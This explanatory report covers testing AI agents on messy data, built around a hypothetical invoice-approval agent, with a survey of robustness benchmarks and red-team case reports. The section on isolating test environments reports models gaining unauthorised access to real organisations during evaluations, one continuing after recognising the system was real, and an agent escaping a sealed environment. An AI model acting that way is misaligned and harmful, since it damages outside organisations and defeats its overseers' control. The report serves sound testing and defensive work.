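On clean invoices the agent is right 97 per cent of the time, and a demonstration with tidy examples would have shown little else. Duplicates look like the worst defect, with 64 wrong approvals against 7 for ambiguous dates. But duplicates are rare. The 5 in every 1,000 invoices would lead to 1.6 wrong approvals at the tested rate, whereas the 200 ambiguous dates would lead to 7, compared with 3 if those dates had been clear. The dates therefore add about four wrong approvals per 1,000 invoices and the duplicates fewer than two. (Counts this small carry a wide margin of error.)

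Misread names add no wrong approvals, but they cause 31 needless holds, so the agent might save clerks no time at a wholesaler with many poor scans.

### Checking relations between answers

The clerks had to decide the correct result for all 200 clean invoices, and they could hardly do the same for 20,000. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any way to tell whether an output is right. Metamorphic testing gets around the problem by changing an input in a known way and checking whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces the method to a 1998 proposal by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu.

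For the invoice agent, the tester might require that:

- putting the invoice lines in a different order leaves the decision and the total unchanged
- doubling every quantity on both the order and the invoice doubles the cost of the goods
- adding an item that nobody ordered never turns a held invoice into an approved one

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) formally defines such a relation as R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ, where X is the set of possible inputs, Y is the set of possible outputs and n is the number of runs the tester compares. R contains the combinations of inputs and outputs that are acceptable together. With two runs, the tester reports a failure if the combination of the original invoice, the reordered invoice and both decisions is not in R.

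Metamorphic testing scales well because once somebody has written a relation, a program can apply it to any number of invoices without knowing the right answer for any of them. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) used 36 relations to run about 560,000 tests on three language models, an average of about 5,000 for each relation on each model.

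But an agent that approves everything would satisfy the first and third of the wholesaler's relations, because its decisions never change. Metamorphic tests detect inconsistency, and a consistently wrong agent passes them, so the wholesaler still needs its 200 marked invoices. A badly chosen relation can also raise false alarms. If a supplier gives a discount on large orders, doubling the quantities should not double the cost.

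### Choosing combinations of defects

Real invoices often have more than one defect, since a bad scan can damage both the name and the date. Eight defect types form 28 pairs. If each defect can be present or absent, there are 2⁸, or 256, combinations, including the clean version. Testing every pair on all 200 invoices takes 5,600 decisions, testing every combination takes 51,200, and running each combination five times takes 256,000.

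The wholesaler has to choose which pairs of defects to test. It can start with pairs that occur together in its sample of 1,000, but it should also test pairs in which one defect could disable the check for the other. Suppose the agent looks for duplicates by searching for earlier invoices under the supplier's name. It wrongly approves 64 invoices with a duplicate alone and 3 with a misread name alone. With both defects, it wrongly approves 117, compared with about 67 if the separate results are added, because the search under the misread name finds no earlier invoice.

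Some pairs of defects make less informative tests than single defects. For example, an invoice should be held if it is a duplicate or if it lacks a currency. If a test invoice has both defects, an agent that notices only one still passes.

Testers can cover all the pairs with fewer versions of the test set by putting several defects in each. Six versions, one clean and the others with about five defects each, are enough for every pair to appear together in at least one version and for each defect in the pair to appear without the other in at least one. When the agent fails on a version with several defects, the tester has to remove them one by one to find the cause, so this design works well for checking a repaired agent that usually passes but poorly for an agent with many known faults.

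### Repeated runs and component tests

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so a single run may mislead. IMDA advises repeating tests and looking at the average, lowest and highest scores. Where money is short, it suggests running the full set once and repeating a smaller part, such as the borderline cases. If the wholesaler runs its clean invoices a second time and 4 of the 200 decisions change, it can't conclude much from the irrelevant pages, which raised errors only from 6 to 9, though this doubt doesn't apply to the duplicates. Running the same invoice five times doesn't replace testing five different invoices, because it shows only how consistent the agent is on that one.

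Output tests show that the agent fails, and component tests help locate the failure. IMDA compares retrieval-augmented generation to an open-book exam, in which a student may turn to the wrong chapter or misunderstand the right one. It measures retrieval with recall, the share of necessary documents that the software found, and precision, the share of found documents that were necessary. Suppose an invoice requires the order, the delivery note and the current price list. The software fetches the order, the delivery note, last year's price list and two emails. Its recall is two out of three and its precision is two out of five.

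To find out why the system used the old price list, the tester can bypass retrieval and give the model the current list directly. If the errors then fall from 24 to 7, retrieval caused most of them, and rewriting the model's instructions would have done little to reduce them.

IMDA also recommends a grounding test, which checks whether the documents supplied to the model support each statement in its answer. This is useful when there is no reference answer, as with a staff helpdesk whose policies keep changing. The test does not catch outdated sources. If the price list is a year old, the answer "The agreed price is £40" can pass the test and still be wrong, so somebody also has to check the documents.

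### Grading the failures

IMDA recommends that deployers set the pass mark before they see the results, and revise it afterwards only with evidence and a written reason. It also advises using "hard gates" for severe or irreversible harm, where even rare failures are unacceptable, and warns that a system scoring 99 per cent can still be dangerous in the remaining 1 per cent of cases. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines the two approaches. Its default pass mark is 95 per cent safe responses, but a single failure on a high-stakes question should be investigated whatever the overall score.

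The wholesaler could similarly allow a few needless holds but no wrong approvals above £10,000. Of the 64 duplicates the agent approved, perhaps 61 were for less than £1,000 and three were for more than £50,000. The wholesaler should base its decision on whether to put the agent into service on those three, even if they hardly affect the average.

*AppSci-Bench* grades its invoice task by a weighted average of correct decisions (0.3), the share of faulty invoices flagged (0.3), naming the right type of fault (0.2) and giving a reason that a clerk could act on (0.2). Using both of the first two measures is sensible, because an agent that held every invoice, including the wholesaler's 200 clean ones, would catch every faulty one but make only 50 correct decisions. The weighted average is useful for comparing systems, but a deployer should be careful with it because well-written reasons can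 partly offset missed faults in the score.

### Calibrating an LLM judge

A simple program can check whether the agent approved or held an invoice. Judging whether its stated reason would help a clerk is harder, and testers often use an LLM judge for this. IMDA notes that LLM judges are flexible and work at scale, but can be inconsistent from run to run and may prefer longer answers. It advises having human experts check a sample. A very low score may come from an error by the judge rather than a problem with the application.

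Checking a sample also makes it possible to correct the judge's score. Suppose the judge accepts 73 per cent of the agent's reasons. The clerks grade a sample of the same reasons, and it turns out that the judge accepts 95 per cent of those they consider good but also 40 per cent of those they consider bad. The true share of good reasons is then:

(observed share − share of bad reasons accepted) ÷ (share of good reasons accepted − share of bad reasons accepted)

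This gives (73 − 40) ÷ (95 − 40), or 60 per cent, so the uncorrected score was 13 points too high. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose a correction based on these two acceptance rates, with a margin of error that accounts for both the test data and the sample graded by people. The correction is unreliable if the judge accepts bad reasons almost as often as good ones, because the divisor is then close to zero and a small error in either rate greatly changes the result.

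Many testers skip this step. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing set-ups either treat the judge's verdicts as correct or apply rough corrections without modelling its uncertainty. The paper also notes that a judge may be better on some parts of a test than on others. The wholesaler's clerks should therefore grade reasons from every defect type, since a judge that recognises a wrong price may miss a duplicate.

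Calibration can also become outdated. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one calibration for several models can reverse a comparison between them. Suppose the wholesaler tries a new model that writes longer reasons, of which only 50 per cent are good. The judge favours longer reasons and now accepts 60 per cent of the bad ones, so it accepts 77.5 per cent overall. The old calibration corrects this to 68 per cent, above the old model's 60 per cent, so the new model appears better when it is actually worse. The clerks need to grade a new sample whenever the model changes.

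### Real records or artificial ones

Real invoices contain the right defects in the right proportions, but they also contain names, bank details and prices that the wholesaler may not be free to share with an outside tester or another company's LLM judge. The wholesaler can run the tests on its own computers or mask the sensitive details. Masking needs care because it may remove the defects. If the software replaces both "Hartmann" and "Hartrnann" with "Supplier 12", it has repaired the scanning error. If it gives them different numbers, nobody can tell that they were the same supplier.

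Artificial records avoid the privacy problem but are often too clean. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* acknowledges that its simulated records may lack the noise of real ones, which is why its researchers added noise afterwards. However, they could add only the kinds of defects they had thought of.

A mixture of real and artificial data is usually best. IMDA describes how the testing firm Resaro examined an assistant that summarises alerts about possible money laundering for the Singapore company Tookitaki. Resaro created representative alerts from a sample of high-risk cases and introduced realistic errors, such as missing values and inconsistent numbers, into 100 of its 400 test samples. The wholesaler could likewise invent suppliers and amounts, keep the layouts of its real invoices, and copy defects from the 1,000 it examined. It could then test the system on a small set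 of real invoices, kept on its own computers, to check whether the artificial ones had made the task too easy.

### Isolating the test environment

An agent that can approve payments may make real ones during a test if it is connected to the live system. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in July and August 2026 that their models had reached real organisations from test environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment.

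The earliest cases dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. The two organisations it had reached by the time of its announcement had not noticed anything. On 5 August Meta disclosed a similar incident, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Irregular had again set up the test wrongly. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying that the incident was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed and involved no escape from a sealed environment.

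These models were told to break into something, and Anthropic's ran without the usual safeguards, so an invoice agent is unlikely to do anything comparable. But any company can be wrong about what its test environment is connected to. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells the models, and it has been discussing an independent review with the evaluation organisation METR. By Anthropic's own account, one of the models continued after recognising that the system was real, so testers can't rely on a model to stop by itself.

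Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the test and watching the logs while it runs could have helped. Testers need to watch the logs even when the environment is sealed, because OpenAI's agent got out of a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw, The Straits Times reports. For the wholesaler, isolation means a copy of its database, email addresses that belong to nobody, and a payment tool that records each instruction without sending money. Before giving the agent its first invoice, the tester should try to pay somebody a penny from inside the test environment and check that the payment fails.

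## Controlled experiments with imperfect data

The wholesaler's tester changes the invoices but keeps the agent the same, so any difference in the results must come from the data or from chance. Researchers used this design on image classifiers and simple language software before they used it on agents, and they have tested far more systems than one company could.

### Damaged images, CheckList and underspecification

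In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created ImageNet-C by damaging the test pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They applied 15 types of damage, including blur, snow, pixelation and low contrast, each at five levels of severity. They then used it to test models that had learned only from clean pictures.

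A model's score on ImageNet-C is its error rate as a percentage of AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 types of damage. AlexNet got 43.5 per cent of clean pictures wrong, while ResNet-50, a newer model, got 23.9 per cent wrong. ResNet-50 also did better on damaged pictures, scoring 76.7 against AlexNet's 100. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress between the two models when they counted only the errors that the damage added.

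"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" defines corruption robustness as average accuracy over many kinds of damage, with more weight on the common kinds. In symbols this is E[P(f(c(x)) = y)], where x is a picture, y is its correct label, f is the model, c is a kind of damage and E is the average over c. Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the worst small change instead of the average. The difference matters for planted instructions because an attacker can choose the wording that works best, so good average accuracy on data with accidental defects is little evidence that a model will resist them. The paper's ImageNet-C benchmark gives all 15 kinds of damage equal weight, although most cameras encounter poor light more often than snow.

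A year later, *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented CheckList, a method for testing language software. It arranges tests in a grid, with skills such as handling negation in the rows and three types of test in the columns. One type uses simple sentences with known answers. The other two are metamorphic tests, which change the text in a way that should either leave the answer unchanged or move it in a known direction.

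Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to test commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Swapping two neighbouring letters changed the verdict in 5.6 to 10.4 per cent of cases, and replacing one place name with another changed it in 7.0 to 20.8 per cent. The services failed on at least 90 per cent of sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". The research model RoBERTa was right on 94.8 per cent of a standard test, yet failed on 95.4 per cent of CheckList's sentences like "This aircraft is not private", which are neutral. The researchers wrote such sentences to expose faults, so these failure rates are much higher than a customer would see. Still, the team behind one commercial model used CheckList to find new faults in a product that it had tested extensively and that customers were already using.

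D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain why a good test score can hide such differences. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data, much as one equation with two unknowns has many solutions.

Suppose a developer trains a model to find the amount due on invoices, using 10,000 examples where that amount is beside the word "Total" and is also the last number on the page. The model can learn to pick the number beside "Total" or the last number on the page, and either rule gives a perfect score on more invoices of this kind. The rules give different answers once a supplier prints a telephone number at the foot of the page. Nothing in the training data favours the right rule, so which one the model learns may depend on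 the random numbers used to start training.

To test the idea, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in those random numbers. On ordinary pictures, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated pictures from ImageNet-C, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on one type of damage was not predicted by its accuracy on ordinary pictures or on other types of damage. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease likewise varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training data.

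A more familiar explanation for failures after deployment is that the training data contain a misleading clue, such as the ink that doctors draw around suspicious moles, in which case every copy of the model should learn the same bad rule. With underspecification, the copies have different faults, so a deployer can't assume that a retrained model has the same weaknesses as the version it tested. D'Amour and colleagues used models small enough to train many times, but today's large language models are too big for that.

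### Misspelt and reworded prompts

Typing errors still lower the scores of large language models, including fairly recent ones. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added typing errors to one word in ten in questions from four benchmarks, covering reading comprehension, physical common sense, choosing how a text continues, and school arithmetic. They either replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent letters in the word.

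| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

*Percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four benchmarks.*

With reasoning, a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Misspelt questions reduced GPT-5.4's performance more with reasoning than without it, even though the extra steps might seem likely to help it decipher them.

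Scores fell most on arithmetic questions. Qwen3.5-9B dropped from 84.5 to 56.9 per cent on these questions when letters were out of order, but only to 84.0 per cent when "um" and "you know" were added. Damaging even one word in twenty cut the four small open models' average arithmetic score from about 69 per cent to 62 per cent with wrong keystrokes and 55 per cent with swapped letters.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to how models process text. A model splits text into tokens, which are common words or parts of words, and a misspelt word usually breaks into several unusual tokens. The model gives these fragments too much attention, or weight, when it works out the answer. When the researchers restored the attention pattern of the clean question but left the misspelt words in place, three of the four open models did worse. Restoring both the words and the attention recovered between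 45 and 71 per cent of the lost accuracy in three models. The researchers believe this is why spell-checking, or asking the model to repair the question first, did not reliably help.

The evidence for this mechanism is uneven. In one comparison, questions with swapped letters broke into about as many fragments as questions with wrong keystrokes, yet Llama-3.1-8B answered 68.2 per cent of the former correctly and 64.2 per cent of the latter. It answered 69.4 per cent of the clean questions correctly. Most of the failures in arithmetic also involved damaged numbers. A reader can understand "expkains" but can't recover 48 once a typo has turned it into 84, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from questions whose correct answer had changed.

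The effect of typing errors depends on the task. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), a noise level of 10 per cent barely affected how well Qwen models decided whether one sentence follows from another. Their scores on arithmetic in several languages fell from about 40 to about 27 per cent, though only at a noise level of 70 per cent. *LANTERN* (2026) reports that the small model Phi-3.5-mini lost 10.6 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam, while typing errors had no clear effect on the harder science questions of GPQA. *LANTERN* attributes this to the difficulty of the questions, since a model that already gets most of them wrong has little room to do worse. These results suggest that an assistant that sorts complaints by department needs less testing with misspelt text than one that calculates refunds.

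Rewording a text seems to reduce a model's accuracy less than misspelling it, if the meaning stays the same. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a language model marked students' answers that researchers had altered. Paraphrases made little difference, while typing errors and simulated scanning errors lowered its accuracy. Replacing words with synonyms lowered it most, but some of the synonyms changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so the model may have been right to mark those answers down. Testers who generate variations automatically should read a sample of them before they attribute errors to the model.

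According to *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), different kinds of perturbation are largely equivalent, and changes such as replacing spaces with tabs have only a minor effect. This does not fit well with the results of Zhu and colleagues, in which filler words had almost no effect and misspellings had a large one. The claim may be true of changes that leave the words intact.

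### Changed numbers and irrelevant statements

Researchers sometimes misidentify the cause of a fall in scores. In the GSM-Symbolic study, Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, and made 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. They reported that 25 models did consistently worse on the variants, and concluded that the models had no genuine ability to reason.

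In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The 5,000 variants come from 100 questions, and a model that fails one version of a hard question will probably fail others, so the variants are not 5,000 independent tests. Długosz and colleagues allowed for this by giving each question its own difficulty level in their analysis.

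They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the original questions, so Mirzadeh and colleagues had made the arithmetic harder while trying to test whether the models depended on familiar wording. After adjusting for the larger numbers, the effect was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. Five of the eight models also showed no significant drop with any of four other ways of presenting the problem.

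The re-evaluation weakens the general claim but does not show that the variants are harmless. With only 100 questions, a small drop could easily fail to reach statistical significance, and it did not include the four OpenAI models from the original study.

Długosz and colleagues also left out the versions to which Mirzadeh's team had added irrelevant statements, so their re-evaluation does not show whether such statements cause errors. Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on what the extra text says. Filler words did almost no harm in the typing experiment. In *AgentNoiseBench*, surplus material in tool responses did less damage than failed calls. An extra sentence containing a second price is probably more harmful than filler words or surplus tool output.

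### Scanned, outdated and conflicting documents

A misspelt question still reaches the model, but a scanning error can stop the search software from finding a document, and the model cannot correct an error in a document it never receives. *OCR Hinders RAG* (2024) introduced OHRBench, a benchmark that traces such errors from the scan through retrieval to the final answer, using questions based on documents from seven fields. It separates semantic noise, where the scanning software misreads the content, from formatting noise, where it reads the content correctly but represents an element, such as a table, inconsistently.

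*Lost in OCR Translation* (2025) summarises the finding: even the best scanning software often failed to produce a good collection of documents for retrieval. It also cites work from 2023 in which more scanning errors led to less accurate retrieval, and a multilingual study in which misread characters led to more wrong answers. Scanning software has improved since then, and newer systems can search images of the pages without first turning them into text, which their developers claim makes them more robust. A deployer can check this claim by running the same questions on its own scans and on clean copies of the same pages.

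Outdated documents need a different experiment because their text may be fully legible. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) contains 511,962 artificial company documents, including nearly identical pairs in which one document replaces the other. To answer a question about such a pair, the system has to find both documents and work out which is current. The scoring detects answers that give only the old information. Other questions test whether the system can find every document it needs, since a plausible selection may omit an essential one.

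These conflicts are more clear-cut than many in business. In the benchmark, one document always replaces the other, so there is a right answer. A company with two addresses for a supplier may have no record of which came later. A good score would show that a system can follow evidence of what is current, but the system could still choose badly without such evidence. In the earlier *AgentCheck* result, three of five agents presented a 2011 census figure as current, which suggests that agents often treat old data as current even when its date is visible.

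### Faulty responses from tools

Faulty tool responses seem to reduce agents' performance more than badly worded requests do. *AgentNoiseBench* took its types of noise from records of real use and tested 24 models on them. On average, the models scored about a fifth lower than in clean conditions. GPT-5.2 with reasoning completed 81 per cent of simulated customer-service tasks in clean conditions, 72 per cent with noisy requests and 61 per cent with faulty tool responses. A model can often guess what a badly worded request means, but it can't work out what is in a database from general knowledge.

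The researchers tuned the noise to lower the score of one model, OpenAI's o3, as far as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. The results are therefore closer to performance under bad conditions than under average ones. However, the tuned noise doesn't seem to hurt o3 in particular. With faulty tools, o3 lost 13 points and GPT-5.2 lost 20 on the same tasks.

In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested seven models on single tool calls, damaging one stage of the call at a time. The models had to choose a tool, fill in its fields and interpret the response.

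| What the researchers damaged | Average of seven models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| Names and descriptions of tools | 91.8 | 96.8 | 85.6 |
| The user's request | 77.3 | 78.5 | 78.1 |
| The running of the tool, for example with timeouts | 68.8 | 74.5 | 70.8 |
| The content of the tool's response | 45.5 | 56.8 | 50.3 |

*Percentage of tasks that the models completed correctly, averaged over light, medium and heavy damage.*

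Some of these failures are easy to fix. When Zheng and colleagues put a plain name beside each obscure tool name, GPT-5.4-mini got all 30 tasks right, up from 21. Bad responses are harder to repair because they may no longer contain the information.

Two defects together did more harm than either alone. Across five pairs at medium severity, average success was 44.8 per cent with both defects and 62.1 per cent with only the more harmful one. The wholesaler would see this effect if a scanning error in a supplier's name hid a duplicate invoice. Zheng and colleagues chose pairs that were easy to interpret and left out some on which every model scored close to zero, so the exact figures are of little use to a deployer whose data has other pairs.

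Real tasks usually take more than one tool call. In *Bench2Robust*, an Amazon study, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on longer tasks from ten sets, most of them simulated customer service for a shop, an airline or a telecoms company. Each tool call had a 40 per cent chance of going wrong, with a limit of five faults per task. Scores fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points. The exception was on a set of only 50 tasks and may be due to chance.

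Scores on clean data were a poor guide to which model would handle faults best. On one set of shop tasks with no tool faults, GLM-4.7 completed 72.7 per cent and MiniMax-M2.5 completed 71.0 per cent. With faults, GLM-4.7 fell to 43.8 per cent and MiniMax-M2.5 only to 61.3 per cent. A company that chose between them on clean data would have picked GLM-4.7, the worse model for a system with unreliable tools. Even when every tool worked, the seven models completed only 41 to 65 per cent of another set of shop tasks.

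A failure that nobody notices is a different matter from one that stops the task. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models 24 tasks with several steps and put one fault into each run. Some faults came with an explicit error message, such as a timeout. Others were quiet, for example a number that was wrong by 20 to 60 per cent in an otherwise normal response. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of runs with an explicit error and 58.8 per cent of runs with a quiet one. They also reported problems in 26.8 per cent of runs where Kraishan had changed nothing, so they noticed fewer of the quiet faults than 58.8 per cent suggests. (The test environment sometimes produced errors of its own.)

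In some runs, the agent may have had no way to notice the error. If a tool returns a price of £260 for a flight that costs £200, and the agent has no other source for the price, it cannot detect the mistake. The experiment is a fairer test when another record contradicts the false value. An LLM judge decided whether an agent had treated the result as a problem, and its decisions matched a person's on 85.9 per cent of the runs they both graded.

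In *AgentNoiseBench*, failed calls reduced scores more than any other tool fault, while Kraishan found that agents usually notice explicit errors. These findings can both be true, because an agent may notice that a tool is down but have no other way to finish the task. In Kraishan's experiment, the fault occurred only once, and the agent could try again after a timeout. For a deployer, an unfinished task is often a smaller problem than a fault that produces no error message, because a clerk can see the unfinished task, whereas the fault may lead to a payment that looks normal. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) reports that some inconsistencies that barely register as unusual to the model can still make an agent more likely to change a record instead of looking something up again.

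Reasoning doesn't reliably protect agents against imperfect data. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with versions from the same families that answer directly. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often and changed their plans 10.4 points more often, with no difference in how many tasks they rescued. *AgentNoiseBench* also concludes that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, but its figures are less clear. With faulty tools, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score on the customer-service tasks fell from 71 to 48 per cent without reasoning, and from 73 to 57 per cent with it.

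Telling an agent to be careful does not seem to help much either. When Kraishan added an instruction to check each result, the agents noticed no more faults. Specific information worked better in an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who gave the small model Qwen3-4B a record of which errors are usually temporary and which other tools it could use. Its score on shop tasks with faults rose from 20.1 to 36.9 per cent without retraining. Without faults it scored 64.3 per cent, so most of the loss remained.

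The software around the model also affects what happens after an error. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), Google's agent framework can retry a failed tool up to three times, while OpenAI's framework turns the failure into a message to the model. None of the benchmarks the paper reviews compares different ways of presenting the same error. Deployers therefore can't assume that a model will respond to failures in their application as it did in someone else's experiment.

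### Missing information and unclear requests

The models in *ToolRobustBench* did worst when responses had information missing, completing only 14.2 per cent of these tasks on average. Zheng and colleagues had a person examine 60 of the tasks to see whether the answer was still recoverable. The answer was at least partly recoverable in 68.3 per cent of cases, while the best model's success rate was 27.8 per cent. They conclude that people can recover evidence that models can't.

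That comparison favors people, because the person only had to judge that part of the answer was recoverable, whereas a model had to give all of it. With heavy damage, the person judged even part of the answer recoverable in only 7 of 20 cases. For the other 13, the sensible response is to say that the information is missing, but the benchmark would count that as a failure because it still scores responses against the original answer.

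*Bench2Robust* has a similar gap. Chen and colleagues created training tasks in which every route to the answer is blocked and the agent should hand over to a person. They left these tasks out of the results because the benchmarks they built on give no credit for stopping. They also did not add a reward for stopping, since that might have taught agents to give up too soon.

Unclear requests lead to the same difficulty. In *AgentNoiseBench*, contradictory instructions harmed performance more than any other user-side fault, while vague ones caused only a limited loss. Every task remained solvable, so an agent could succeed by guessing well what a vague request meant. In deployment, an agent that guesses which of three open invoices a clerk means will sometimes pay the wrong one. These experiments measure how well agents carry on with poor information, but they provide much less evidence about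 whether agents know when to stop and ask.

### What newer models handle better

The pattern from ImageNet-C partly holds for language models. The average score on clean questions rose by three points from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. However, GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost slightly more than GPT-4o to wrong-key typos (9.3 points against 8.0) and slightly less to swapped letters (5.0 against 6.0). It answers more misspelt questions correctly mainly because it answers more questions correctly overall.

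Models have made more progress in handling faulty tools. On the customer-service tasks in *AgentNoiseBench*, faulty tools cut GPT-4.1's score from 56 to 30 per cent, a loss of nearly half. GPT-5.2 with reasoning lost about a quarter of its score, and the 61 per cent it reached with faulty tools was higher than GPT-4.1's score with working ones. Part of that difference may come from reasoning, which GPT-4.1 does not use.

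Filler words, plain rewording and unfamiliar tool names now cause good models little trouble, and agents usually recognise an error message. Misspelt numbers, contradictory instructions and missing or false content in a tool's response still cause many failures. Better reading is of limited help with these, because the model needs information that the data no longer contain or has to doubt a value that looks normal. The newest commercial models in these experiments are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The stronger models may score higher, but they will still need a second source to recognise a wrong price that looks plausible.

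### Artificial noise and natural mess

Nearly all of these drops come from defects that researchers made on purpose. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) cites work by Kumar and colleagues in which people's own misspellings also significantly lowered the performance of language models. But a drop of ten points with artificial errors may not mean a similar drop with real ones.

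D'Amour and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between artificially corrupted and natural pictures. They tested their 50 models on both ImageNet-C and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. The standard deviation of the models' scores on ObjectNet was 0.2 points, twice that on ordinary pictures but far below the 2.4 points with artificial pixelation. Yet any two models disagreed on 51 per cent of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25 per cent of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object. The disagreements mostly cancelled out in the total scores. Someone who had only the pixelation results would have expected much larger gaps between the models' total scores on ObjectNet.

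Researchers often choose the amount of damage for convenience, which is one reason for caution. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), which compares natural and artificial changes to reading passages, sets the artificial ones at 30 per cent because that is the software's default. *Bench2Robust* uses a 40 per cent rate of faulty calls as a deliberate stress test, and scores rose when Chen and colleagues lowered the rate to 5 per cent.

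The kind of error introduced can also be unrealistic. Random letter swaps resemble English typing mistakes, whereas Chinese users often type the sound of a word and pick the characters from a list, so a slip can produce a correctly written but wrong word. The READIN benchmark, cited in the Japanese study, contains such errors as well as speech-recognition mistakes, many of which a spell-checker would accept.

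Natural defects also tend to occur together. For example, the supplier with the oldest accounting software may send both the worst scans and the strangest date formats. Researchers who spread errors at random miss these connections, and the results for pairs of defects in *ToolRobustBench* suggest that they may underestimate the harm as a result. High rates of damage push the estimate up, so a deployer can't tell from a published figure whether its own losses will be larger or smaller.

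None of these experiments tests one business application on both its company's naturally messy records and artificially damaged copies of the clean ones. The wholesaler could do this with the invoices it has already collected, by comparing the agent's error rate on real invoices with misread names to its error rate on clean invoices with the same fault added. If the rates are close, it can use artificial invoices for later tests with more confidence. If the agent makes many more errors on the real invoices, they probably contain a defect the tester has not thought of, and the tester can look for it in the invoices on which only the real version fails.

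## Case reports from companies and outside testers

Companies test their applications on their own records, but they publish far less about these tests than researchers publish about experiments. The fullest public accounts come from Microsoft's AI Red Team and from two programmes in Singapore that pair companies with outside testers. These accounts cover applications that companies use or plan to use, and some describe faults that a researcher would probably not have thought to look for. They seldom report how often an application fails.

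### Microsoft's operations

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's red team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. The products included both bare models and finished applications. They describe five cases in some detail.

One tested application used generative AI to process videos. The testers scanned the services behind it and found an old version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video files, that allowed server-side request forgery. In this attack, an outsider gets a company's server to send requests on the outsider's behalf, which is dangerous because the server can reach machines inside the company's network that the outsider can't. The testers uploaded a specially prepared file and watched the replies for details of internal systems. A real attacker might then have gained wider access rights.

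The application's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access, so that another similar flaw would do less harm. No test of the model would have found the flaw. An invoice agent is similarly exposed, because some program has to open each attachment before the model reads it. A tester who checks only how the model interprets the text will miss flaws in that program.

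In another case, testers checked an image generator for gender bias by sending each prompt 50 times. They wrote the prompts as an ordinary user might, describing people in everyday situations without mentioning gender, such as a secretary talking to a boss in a conference room. A single picture of a female secretary could easily be chance, but 48 out of 50 would be hard to explain that way.

Bullwinkel and colleagues print four of the pictures but do not report how many of the secretaries were women. They call the weakness "model bias" and do not say whether Microsoft changed the generator afterwards.

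Microsoft's paper gives no failure rates for the other operations either. It doesn't state how many of the 100 products passed, how many serious faults the team found or how many of those the product teams repaired before release. The five cases can't be treated as representative of the rest, because the team chose them to illustrate its lessons. Two of the five involve users with no hostile intent, but none involves faulty business records. Microsoft doesn't name the products in these cases, so nobody outside the company can repeat the tests. The paper is good evidence that such faults occur in products from a large and experienced company, but it provides almost no evidence of how common they are.

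### What the companies in Singapore's pilot chose to test

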